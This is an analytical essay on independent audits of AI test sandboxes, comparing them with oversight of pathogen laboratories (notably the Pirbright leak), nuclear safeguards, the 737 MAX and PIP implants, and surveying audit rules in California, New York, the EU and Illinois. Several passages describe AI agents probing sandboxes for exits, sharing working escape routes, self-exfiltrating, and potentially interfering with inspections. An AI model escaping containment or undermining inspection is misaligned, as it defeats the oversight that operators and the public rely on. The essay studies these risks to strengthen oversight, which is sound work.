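Brundage's organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), is mainly a think tank that campaigns for audits and develops standards for them, but it also plans pilot audits. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Brundage names its funders, none of which provides a majority of its money. They include several foundations, the AI Underwriting Company, and current and former employees of leading AI companies, excluding current executives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models.

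Two of these sources deserve some caution. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI systems and has its own certification scheme, so it would benefit if customers started demanding audits. Brundage describes the employees who donate as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but many probably also own shares in the companies, and METR turns such donations down.

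Donors can also create dependence. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. Coefficient Giving also funds AVERI. A donor has less reason to punish an unwelcome finding than Vale had. But if a few foundations pay for most independent research on AI, their interests will influence which questions researchers study.

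Staff also move between developers and auditors. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and was running AVERI little more than a year later. Former employees have the advantage of knowing where a company's problems are likely to be, but they may also have friends there, own shares in it or hold a grudge against it. An auditor who hopes to get a job at a developer has much the same reason to be lenient as one who hopes for another contract.

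Accounting and security firms have established rules on conflicts of interest, which most AI evaluators lack. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord, under which AI companies are to hire outside auditors, does not define independence or specify who qualifies. She would doubt the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it checks, and she wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start. Her argument is sound, but her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain business from the standards she proposes.

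Government institutes are the most financially independent auditors, since no developer can cut their budgets. But governments may want their country's AI companies to succeed, and they buy those companies' products. AISI is also not independent when it audits its own sandbox.

### Private auditors or state inspectors

The best argument for private auditors is that they may be more skilled and faster than governments. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone would have the technical expertise, capacity and agility to keep standards high. Private organisations can pay more than a government department, which helps them compete with developers for the same people. They can also work across borders. After the Brumadinho dam collapse, the German government told the BBC that it ultimately had no responsibility in the matter, although TÜV SÜD is a German company.

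State inspectors don't depend on the companies they inspect for business. The law can let them enter without an invitation, demand records and stop an unsafe operation, as regulators do with aircraft and medical devices. METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic, but it can't shut down a sandbox. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution because the regulator could disconnect their electricity, which no private auditor could have threatened to do.

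Gujarat's history suggests that neither government inspection nor private auditing is enough alone. The state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing, but the private audits failed too. The system that worked combined the two. Private firms took the measurements, someone other than the plant chose and paid them, independent engineers repeated some of their work, and a regulator with real powers received the results.

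This seems the most promising model for containment as well. A government office would need only a small staff to choose the auditors, hold the money and order repeat tests, and could leave most of the technical work to specialists. Brundage favours a similar model, in which a non-profit overseer pays private-sector salaries and can impose fines or withdraw an auditor's accreditation. He thinks government approval before each release will rarely, if ever, be the right approach.

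### The proposed safeguards

Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The obvious candidate is a *pooled fee*, in which every developer pays into a common fund and the fund hires the auditors. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from a levy on public companies. The fund would need managers whom the developers don't appoint, because otherwise the auditors would still be working for the industry they audit.

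Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can judge whether a leading model hides its abilities, so a draw would often pick the same ones. Many more security firms could test a sandbox's connections, so random assignment could start with containment. A developer would reasonably insist that every firm in the draw pass a security check first.

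Brundage and colleagues also propose *cooling-off periods* for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. Under a similar rule in American accounting, a firm generally can't audit a client for a year after a member of its audit team takes a senior finance job there. Cooling-off periods would exclude more of the qualified people in AI, because so many of those who understand these systems have worked for the companies that build them. Barring people only from auditing their former employer would exclude fewer of them than barring them from all audits.

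They also recommend accreditation, with tiered certificates and specialist endorsements. This could keep out incompetent firms, but it would be a weak defence against the failures described here. Gujarat certified all its pollution auditors, TÜV SÜD was known in Germany for safety, and Andersen was among the best-known accounting firms. Accreditation is useful mainly if someone is willing to revoke it.

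That would be the job of an overseer like the PCAOB, whose standards the government would approve. Brundage and colleagues describe its authority in some detail, but its most valuable task would be to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. It could send a second team to one sandbox in five, unannounced and on the day of the audit, and publish how often the two teams disagreed. Neither Andersen's audits of Enron nor, as far as the published accounts show, TÜV SÜD's certificate was checked this way before the disaster.

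### False respectability

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives the company credibility it hasn't earned. Their best example is the Brumadinho dam. After it collapsed, Vale said that regular internal and external audits had found no sign of an imminent rupture. The claimants in Munich argue that if TÜV SÜD had refused to certify the dam, the authorities would have evacuated communities and people would not have gone into the mine. If they are right, fewer people would have died if the dam had not been certified.

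The damage from a false audit depends on whether anyone believes it. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them, so false readings mostly wasted money and left pollution unchanged. AI audits are more likely to be believed, as the audit at Brumadinho was, because few customers or officials can judge them.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude in its early work. It described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements, with no right to tell outsiders what it had found. A firm that sold audits would have had less reason to reject that label. Brundage, who wants far more auditing, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits" to meet deadlines and make money.

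Still, the charge is a poor reason to wait until audits are perfect, because the alternative for now is usually to take the operator's word. Bad audits can also improve quickly. The Gujarat firms that worked under both systems needed no new staff or equipment to report more honestly. An AI developer's audit is most likely to mislead when it ends in a bare pass from an auditor the developer chose. A report would be much harder to misuse if it listed the sandboxes tested, stated who had paid for the audit, and named any previous auditor who had left without signing.

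## Outside inspection of laboratories, nuclear sites, aircraft and medical devices

Outsiders have inspected the barriers around other hazards for decades. Laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens are the closest match to an AI test environment, because in both, skilled people need to study something harmful behind barriers, and people outside suffer if it escapes.

### Who inspects American pathogen laboratories

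In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program oversees the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health inspectorate (APHIS) run the program together. A laboratory must register before it can hold a listed agent, and the registration lasts at most three years. The program inspects laboratories before granting or renewing a registration, and its inspectors may also visit without notice.

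The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports that inspectors made 196 visits in 2024: 119 by the CDC, 24 by APHIS and 53 by both. Laboratories also received their final reports quickly, after an average of 19 working days in 2025, according to the program's calculations.

During a visit, inspectors walk through the rooms, question staff and check the stock against the inventory. The laboratory or its contractors do most of the engineering tests, and the inspectors examine the results. In high-containment laboratories, these tests show whether air still flows inwards, whether the filters catch fine particles, and whether the equipment that sterilises waste works. Each laboratory must also inspect its own registered rooms every year. The scheme therefore relies heavily on first-party testing, with a state inspector who can recognise a bad result and act on it.

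A case at Fort Detrick in Maryland shows the scheme working well. In 2018 a flood disabled the steam plant that sterilised waste water from the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory, and the laboratory switched to a chemical system. CDC inspectors found problems with the new system in 2019 and suspended the laboratory's work with listed agents, which partly resumed some months later. Nobody outside the laboratory is known to have fallen ill.

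The inspectors can also choose from a range of sanctions. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* starts with an order to fix faults within 30 days. A laboratory with many serious or repeated faults can follow a corrective plan with regular progress reports. An immediate suspension can cover one pathogen, one scientist's work or one room, so inspectors do not have to close a whole laboratory to stop dangerous work.

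The programme has also had failures. For more than a decade, an Army laboratory at Dugway in Utah shipped anthrax samples that it wrongly believed it had killed with radiation. Nearly 200 laboratories received live material before a private company noticed in 2015 that a sample still grew. Inspectors visited Dugway during those years, but a secure room does not stop staff from sending out a dangerous sample they think is harmless.

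In a review of the inspection programme it helps run, the CDC noted complaints that inspectors varied in skill and approach. According to The Scientist, Congress's audit office found in 2017 that the programme lacked independent oversight. It covered 276 laboratories at the time. The two agencies that run the programme also have laboratories that it regulates. They inspect each other's laboratories to reduce this conflict of interest, which is better than inspecting their own, but each still depends on the other's goodwill.

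### The escape from Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey. The disease rarely kills adult cattle, but it causes painful blisters and spreads very fast. Officials had 2,160 animals slaughtered before the outbreak ended, according to the official review, *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008). *A Review of the Regulatory Framework for Handling Animal Pathogens* (Callaghan, 2007) cites early estimates that put the cost above £100 million.

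The virus was a laboratory strain that experts did not believe was circulating in nature. Laboratories at Pirbright, about 4.5 kilometres from the infected field, were using it. A public research body owned the site and leased it to the Institute for Animal Health. The institute sublet part of it to Merial, a vaccine manufacturer, and a very small company also worked inside the institute's laboratories. The institute handled the virus in small amounts, while Merial grew it in batches of 6,000 litres.

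Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, explains how the site disposed of its liquid waste:

1. Each laboratory treated its waste with a disinfectant, which could leave some virus alive.
2. The waste ran through shared underground pipes to a treatment plant.
3. The plant, which the institute operated, added caustic soda and held the waste for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer.

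Because live virus could survive the first step, the pipes counted officially as part of the site's highest-level containment.

Merial's site director told Spratt's team that perhaps 10 per cent of the virus in a batch stayed in the leftover cell debris. Nobody had validated the disinfectant on that debris. Spratt calculated that even if the disinfectant killed 99.99 per cent of the virus, two batches made in July would have sent about a billion infectious units into the pipes. A cow that inhales 12.5 units of this strain has a 50 per cent chance of infection.

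Some of the pipes were probably 50 years old. Investigators from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found cracks, tree roots and unsealed manholes. Spratt says none of these defects would have been a major concern in an ordinary drain. According to HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007), waste water probably leaked into the soil, helped by heavy rain, and builders' vehicles then carried contaminated mud past the farm. This is still the most likely explanation, but Spratt stresses that nobody had shown that the soil contained live virus and that the exact cause may never be known.

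### Who had licensed and inspected the drains

The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had licensed both the institute and Merial to hold the virus. Defra inspected them, usually once a year, but Anderson found that these routine visits were not technical and tested no part of the facilities. In December 2006, eight months before the outbreak, Defra inspected the institute and found it satisfactory overall. It then required two reports a year from the institute instead of four. The pipes appear never to have had regular, thorough inspections.

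The inspector told Anderson he had known that live virus was probably reaching the drains, but he trusted the treatment plant at the end of them. Defra never formally assessed the danger and accepted it as what Anderson calls a "tacit risk". The institute, Merial, Defra and the site's owner had corresponded since 2003 about replacing the pipes, but disagreed about the cost, the specification and Merial's share. When Merial asked Defra in 2004 for its view of a plan, an official answered that the specification was "outwith my competence".

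The institute looked after the pipes, but its biological safety officer did not know that Merial expected the waste in them to contain live virus.

The gap was harder to see because two inspectorates visited Merial. A separate Defra agency checked that Merial followed good manufacturing practice, so Defra's own inspector concentrated on waste, and the two did not exchange reports. Merial's managers told Callaghan that the manufacturing rules were the main influence on how they worked. Those rules exist to keep live virus out of the vaccine, so a factory could follow them fully and still release live virus into its drains.

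Defra also had other interests in the site. Spratt says it paid for about 65 per cent of the institute's work at Pirbright, while Anderson's budget figures for 2007–08 give 43 per cent of the funding. Defra was the largest customer on either figure. It also bought from Merial, and its chief vet sat on the institute's governing body in a personal capacity. Most importantly, Defra relied on Pirbright to diagnose animal diseases in an emergency, and sent the samples there when the cattle in Surrey fell ill.

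Callaghan concluded that a department with such a strong interest in keeping the laboratory open could not guarantee independent decisions, though he did not doubt the officials' integrity. Defra's sanctions made this worse. It could withdraw a licence or ask the local council to prosecute, for a maximum fine of £5,000, but as far as Callaghan knew, no council had ever prosecuted. When Defra was worried about biosecurity at the institute, it issued licences for shorter periods.

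Callaghan believed that an independent and technically expert regulator would at least have asked for confirmation that the drains worked. That seems right, but independence alone would not have been enough. *The regulatory framework*, a 2008 parliamentary report by the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills, states that one senior vet inspected all the highest-risk animal laboratories in less than half his working time. An equally overstretched vet from another department would probably also have missed the cracks in the drains.

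Defra officials told the committee they did not accept that the regulatory system had caused the release, because the site's managers were responsible for biosecurity. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) reported HSE findings that gave the managers a defence: live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, but Merial had complied with its duty to treat the waste first.

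### What the reviews changed

Callaghan recommended that HSE take over from Defra. HSE had no authority over biosecurity at Pirbright, but it already regulated laboratories that handled human pathogens. Its unit for this work had 15 specialist inspectors and a budget of about £1.5 million, while Defra was spending about £100,000 a year on inspecting and licensing animal laboratories. HSE's unit covered many more laboratories, so the gap in spending per laboratory was smaller than the gap in totals, but Callaghan still thought Defra's effort was too small for the task.

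The government accepted his recommendations. HSE became responsible for inspection and enforcement on 28 April 2008, while Defra continued to issue the licences. The government said that some live work had continued in certain buildings at the institute, but that it would not allow any elsewhere on the site until HSE had inspected the facilities and procedures there.

Callaghan wanted a more ambitious reform, a single set of rules for human, animal and genetically modified pathogens by the end of 2008. According to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, the powers of the Scottish and Welsh governments and differences between the underlying laws made this impossible, and officials settled for other arrangements from April 2015.

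Merial got its licence back on 6 November 2007, after improvements that Defra had specified with HSE's help. On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial's plant again released live virus into the drains, but this time the improved drains contained it.

But the licence also required Merial and the institute to agree how they would share information, and they had not done so. The institute told Anderson that it did not know Merial had restarted production. The inspectors had checked the pipes but apparently had not checked that the agreement existed, which they could have done by phoning each side.

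### How inspectors keep track of nuclear material

Pathogen inspectors mostly assume that a laboratory wants its barriers to work, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to allow for the possibility that its host is cheating. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to make them. These checks, called *safeguards*, are separate from reactor safety inspections.

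The state first declares its nuclear sites and material. The agency then compares the declaration with what it can measure. For each site and period, it calculates the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

> MUF = (opening stock + arrivals) − (departures + closing stock)

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero if nobody has removed anything and every measurement is exact. Inspectors can count the fuel at an ordinary reactor because it comes in solid assemblies, but at a plant that dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, they have to rely on measurements with a margin of error.

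Suppose such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error of the yearly balance is 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. If inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss and no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the loss has to be about 3.3 standard errors:

> 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, so inspectors relying on a yearly balance at this plant could miss enough material for more than thirty bombs. The agency therefore calculates balances more often at large plants and combines them with other methods.

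| Method | What it can detect | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and accounting | Missing material, or records that don't add up | A complete list of sites and accurate measurements |
| Seals | That someone has opened a container since the last visit | A correct check of the contents before sealing, and inspectors who come back |
| Cameras | Movements of material between visits | Power, a clear view and a host that leaves them in place |
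| Inspections | Differences between the declaration and the site | Access to the right rooms, at short enough notice |
| Environmental samples | Traces of undeclared processing | Access to the building and good laboratory analysis |

The greatest weakness of nuclear inspections is that they rely on states to declare their sites. During the 1980s, Iraq passed inspections of its declared material while it worked secretly on a weapon, partly at Tuwaitha, a site the inspectors visited regularly. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 it introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear.

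Inspectors can detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) analysed samples from North Korea and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused a request to inspect two further sites, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022, which left a gap in the record that new cameras could not fill. The agency can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it can't force the country to admit inspectors.

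### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

American nuclear companies check how well they run their plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends roughly two weeks at a site. The team watches people work in the control room and on maintenance jobs, then gives the plant an overall grade.

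INPO keeps its reports confidential. But the heads of the companies learn one another's grades, and the industry's own insurer takes them into account, so a poor grade is embarrassing and expensive. The companies also know that an accident at one plant could turn the public and regulators against all of them.

The main strength of *peer review* is that an experienced plant worker can spot bad habits that break no rule, such as a crew that has stopped questioning a flickering gauge. Peer review depends on staff being candid with the reviewers, which is the usual argument for confidentiality, and on the reviewers being willing to criticise people they may meet again.

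It also depends on a government regulator with the power to close a plant. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism then carried more weight, and senior executives left the following year.

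Peer reviewers and government inspectors can both miss a physical fault. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate through the thick steel of the reactor lid, down to a thin inner lining. Workers discovered the hole in 2002, during repairs that followed an inspection the NRC had demanded. Neither the NRC's resident inspectors nor INPO's peer reviewers had recognised the problem, although the corrosion had gone on for years.

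### What the regulator didn't know about the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators depend more heavily on the companies they regulate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new airliner meets safety standards before it can carry passengers, but the law lets the agency delegate much of the work. About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to make checks on the FAA's behalf, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The FAA at first kept more of the work on the 737 MAX. But by November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans, according to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general.

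The MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. In the version Boeing first described to the FAA, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor at a time.

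Boeing did not give the FAA a safety assessment that covered the stronger version of MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, and neither did the officials who decided what training pilots needed. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

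The FAA had the right to examine everything, but it never properly examined the final version of MCAS as a whole, including what would happen if the sensor failed and how quickly pilots would react. Delegation was only part of the cause, since FAA engineers might have misjudged MCAS too. But it meant that the people best placed to object worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the employees who made checks for the FAA and answered the question said they had felt undue pressure.

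Congress tightened the delegation system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Congress kept delegation because the FAA has far too few engineers to do all the work itself.

### What the certifier never saw at PIP

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. About 300,000 women worldwide received them. PIP paid the German certifier TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system, which TÜV Rheinland had approved since 1997. TÜV Rheinland is separate from TÜV SÜD, the group involved at Brumadinho.

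European rules at the time required the certifier to examine the design documents and audit the quality system, but generally not to test implants, visit without warning or check the company's purchase records. TÜV Rheinland therefore saw the documents for the approved gel but never the industrial silicone, which PIP's staff hid, along with the paperwork for it, before the auditors arrived.

French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010 by looking at the materials in the factory, after surgeons had reported that too many implants were rupturing. Comparing the company's purchases of approved gel with its implant sales, much as the IAEA balances nuclear material, might also have exposed the fraud. If the company had bought far less gel than it needed, the implants had to contain something else. Women who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that it should have noticed the shortfall.

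In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that certifiers of medical devices had no general duty to examine products, make surprise visits or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it and that it did what the law required, but French appeal courts have held it negligent. Under newer EU rules, certifiers must test samples and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, though a factory can quickly change its recipe between visits.

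The FAA could have asked for the missing assessment of MCAS, but TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to look for the missing gel. In both cases, the outside body had approved something different from what the public received. The same could happen with AI if a developer showed an auditor a specially prepared sandbox but ran its tests in a different one.

### Barriers that change every week

A three-year registration for a pathogen laboratory rests on the assumption that its concrete, steel and pipes will not change much between visits. An AI sandbox is mostly software, and its operator can rebuild it in an hour. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A yearly inspection like Pirbright's would be nearly useless for a sandbox unless something else covered the time between visits.

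But these industries also inspect things that change. Pirbright's pipes were cracking underground, and the treatment system around them changed several times. The inspector told Anderson that a heat treatment plant had gone out of service in 2003, leaving a chemical process as a stopgap that was still in use in 2007. MCAS was software too, and it changed after it was assessed but before the aircraft was certified. In all these industries, an approval should lapse when the thing approved changes, and AI differs only in that it changes more often.

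A sandbox's connections are also much easier to test than a laboratory's drains. Surveying the drains at Pirbright took cameras and specialist engineers, but a program can try every forbidden connection from inside a sandbox before each run. An outside inspector could leave these tests to the operator and check the results, as American inspectors do with filters.

### How much a standard helps

Pathogen laboratories have detailed standards for filters, air pressure and waste, and the IAEA uses agreed figures for how much plutonium is a concern. But Brundage and colleagues write that standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors are only beginning to develop. Without an agreed standard, an inspector can state an opinion but will find it harder to close a facility or defend that decision in court.

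Standards did not prevent the Pirbright leak, however. The rules already treated the drains as part of containment at the highest level, but nobody checked them. People in the laboratories also told Callaghan that Defra's inspections were a box-ticking exercise, partly because the law did not require a risk assessment. If strict standards for AI are written too early, operators could similarly perfect the listed controls while agents escape by a route the standards don't cover.

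Containment inspectors don't need to wait for a complete standard. They could start with a few rules that nobody seriously disputes, such as requiring that a sandbox described as having no internet access be unable to connect to the internet. Rules on whether a model may have open internet access with its safeguards off will take longer, because they require a judgement about what the model might do.

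### Counting things that can be copied

IAEA accounting works because any plutonium someone takes is missing from the inventory. A model's weights can be copied without removing the original, so an inventory of files would not reveal the copying.

Pathogens have the same problem, since a thief can take a trace and grow more. Witnesses before the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills doubted that laboratories could usefully record quantities of pathogens. For both viruses and AI weights, it makes more sense to monitor what leaves a facility than to keep an inventory of what is inside.

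Some parts of AI development can still be counted, such as computer chips and the computing time each run uses. An inspector could add up the computing time of all the runs on the operator's list and compare it with the total the machines supplied. A large gap would suggest that runs are missing from the list, much as missing plutonium suggests diversion or bad measurement. Like the IAEA's yearly balance, this method would work poorly for small amounts. The computing time of a run in which an AI broke into another company could easily fall within a big data centre's margin of error.

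An inspection based on the operator's list of machines would miss any that the operator had left off, which is how Iraq deceived the IAEA. AI operators may leave machines off unintentionally because they have lost track of an old environment at a vendor. An inspector should therefore build a second list from invoices, cloud accounts and API keys, and ask about every item that appears on only one of them.

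### A pathogen does not plan

The foot-and-mouth virus escaped by chance, through a cracked drain and probably with the help of heavy rain and a muddy lorry. Live virus may have been leaking for years before all of these coincided. An AI agent can search for a way out by trying one exit after another, remembering what failed and, as OpenAI's agents did, telling other agents what worked. It could therefore immediately find a weakness that a virus might never reach.

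A containment test can become outdated sooner for an AI system than for a laboratory. A filter that stops a virus this year will stop it next year if the filter is still intact, because the virus does not get better at passing through filters. But a sandbox that is still intact may not contain a more capable model. American laboratories need approval to work with a new listed agent, and a new AI model deserves at least as much caution.

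The IAEA has the most experience with opponents who plan, so its methods are the best to borrow: seals, short-notice visits, and records that the inspected party can't quietly alter. But its opponent is the host government, since nuclear material can't interfere with an inspection. A contained AI system might, so an inspector might have to distrust the system even when the people running it are honest.

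In another respect, AI containment is easier to test, because testers can use the actual hazard. They can have the model itself attack its sandbox, as Anthropic now requires. This carries some risk, but pathogen inspectors can almost never do the equivalent. At Pirbright, for example, nobody could responsibly have poured live virus into the drains to see where it came out.

### The lessons that carry over

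Callaghan's most useful idea for AI is that a shared site needs a "controlling mind", one person or body responsible for biosecurity across the whole site. At Pirbright, the landlord, the institute, Merial and Defra each held part of that responsibility. Anthropic and Irregular had a similar problem with the test environment they shared. An outside inspector could refuse to begin until the companies had named one person with the authority to stop every run, and could then phone that person to check that they knew they had this role.

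Inspectors should also look hardest at the exits a system is meant to use. Pirbright's laboratories had filtered air and compulsory showers, and HSE found no failure there that could have let the virus out. The virus most likely left through the drain. Merial's site director and Defra's inspector both thought live virus was probably entering the drain, and the inspector relied on the treatment plant at the end to kill it. OpenAI's package server, the one permitted route out of its test environment, was much like that drain.

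INPO's example is harder to copy. Its members mostly had local monopolies when they founded it, so a company lost little by helping a plant in another state. AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them work. They could still share warnings about faults, as happened informally when Irregular told its other customers about the open connection. A confidential channel for such warnings would be cheap, and valuable even if the developers agreed on nothing else.

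An AI inspector would also need sanctions that are mild enough to use. Defra's only strong sanction was to close a laboratory it depended on, and it did very little. The American inspectors can suspend work in a single room. The equivalent for AI would be the power to suspend one sandbox, or all tests run with the safeguards switched off, until the barriers pass a new test. A government that wanted to use a developer's next model would find that much easier to order than a complete shutdown.

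## When high-risk AI must be audited from outside

A federal law lets American inspectors suspend work in a pathogen laboratory. AI developers are subject to newer laws, codes and promises, few of which give outsiders access. California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The EU requires outside assessment of certain systems and asks for it, with exceptions, for the most capable models. Illinois was the first American state to require a yearly outside audit, and the requirement takes effect in 2028.

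### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework* that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that states how much outside evaluators were involved.

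A developer can comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing it.

New York's RAISE Act is very similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), calls for the same framework and the same statement about third-party evaluators. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

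New York's legislature originally passed an audit requirement too. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the clause was dropped after months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence. The maximum penalty for a first violation also dropped to $1 million, a tenth of the original figure, and later violations can cost up to $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's yearly revenue.

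Disclosure still has some value because both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer therefore cannot legally claim an outside evaluation that never happened. But readers learn very little about what the evaluation covered.

### Which European systems need an outside body

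The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "high-risk" for AI with certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure, and for AI that performs a safety function in regulated products. These systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Who carries it out depends on the system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, critical infrastructure or courts | The maker |
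| Biometric systems, if the maker has fully applied official EU standards | The maker or an outside body, as the maker prefers |
| Biometric systems, if those standards don't exist or the maker has not fully applied them | An outside body |
| AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices | The body that assesses the product |

The outside auditors, known as *notified bodies*, are mostly private companies that national authorities have approved. For biometric systems that police or immigration authorities will use, a public authority does the audit instead.

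When makers assess their own systems, they compare their quality management and technical documents with the Act's requirements and sign a declaration. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is a first-party check. Most of the purposes that the EU calls high-risk do not require an outside assessment. According to the Act's preamble, lawmakers wanted to limit outside assessment at first because certifiers lack experience with AI. That is a fair reason for caution, but the limit also gives certifiers fewer chances to gain that experience.

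A maker needs a new assessment after a substantial modification to its system. Otherwise, certificates from notified bodies last up to five years for AI in products and up to four years for other high-risk AI.

The rules requiring these assessments were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and a year later for AI in products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

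### When a developer may do without external evaluators

Since August 2025, separate rules in the AI Act have applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has it. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act lets developers do the evaluation themselves.

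The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. It is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. Broadly, it must score no higher on tests of the relevant abilities, and nothing else known about it should increase the risk.
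- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

A developer's most capable new model should rarely qualify for the first exception. The second is more worrying because there are few qualified evaluators, and none might accept the work if a developer offered poor access. But the developer would have to explain why it had no evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, which makes abuse somewhat harder.

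The code calls for outside evaluation of a model, which is different from an audit of the environment where the developer runs it. Its security commitments come closer to addressing containment, since they treat a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and list sandboxes among the protections.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. It resembles California's and New York's laws, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this requirement as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

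The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the auditor's terms in unusual detail. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the audited company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The report must describe any material deviation from the law, the methods used, the kind of information reviewed, and the auditor's conflicts of interest. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor ran tests or only reviewed documents.

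The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, an arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. A fee that doesn't depend on the result does prevent the crudest form of pressure. The Act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but not for AI.

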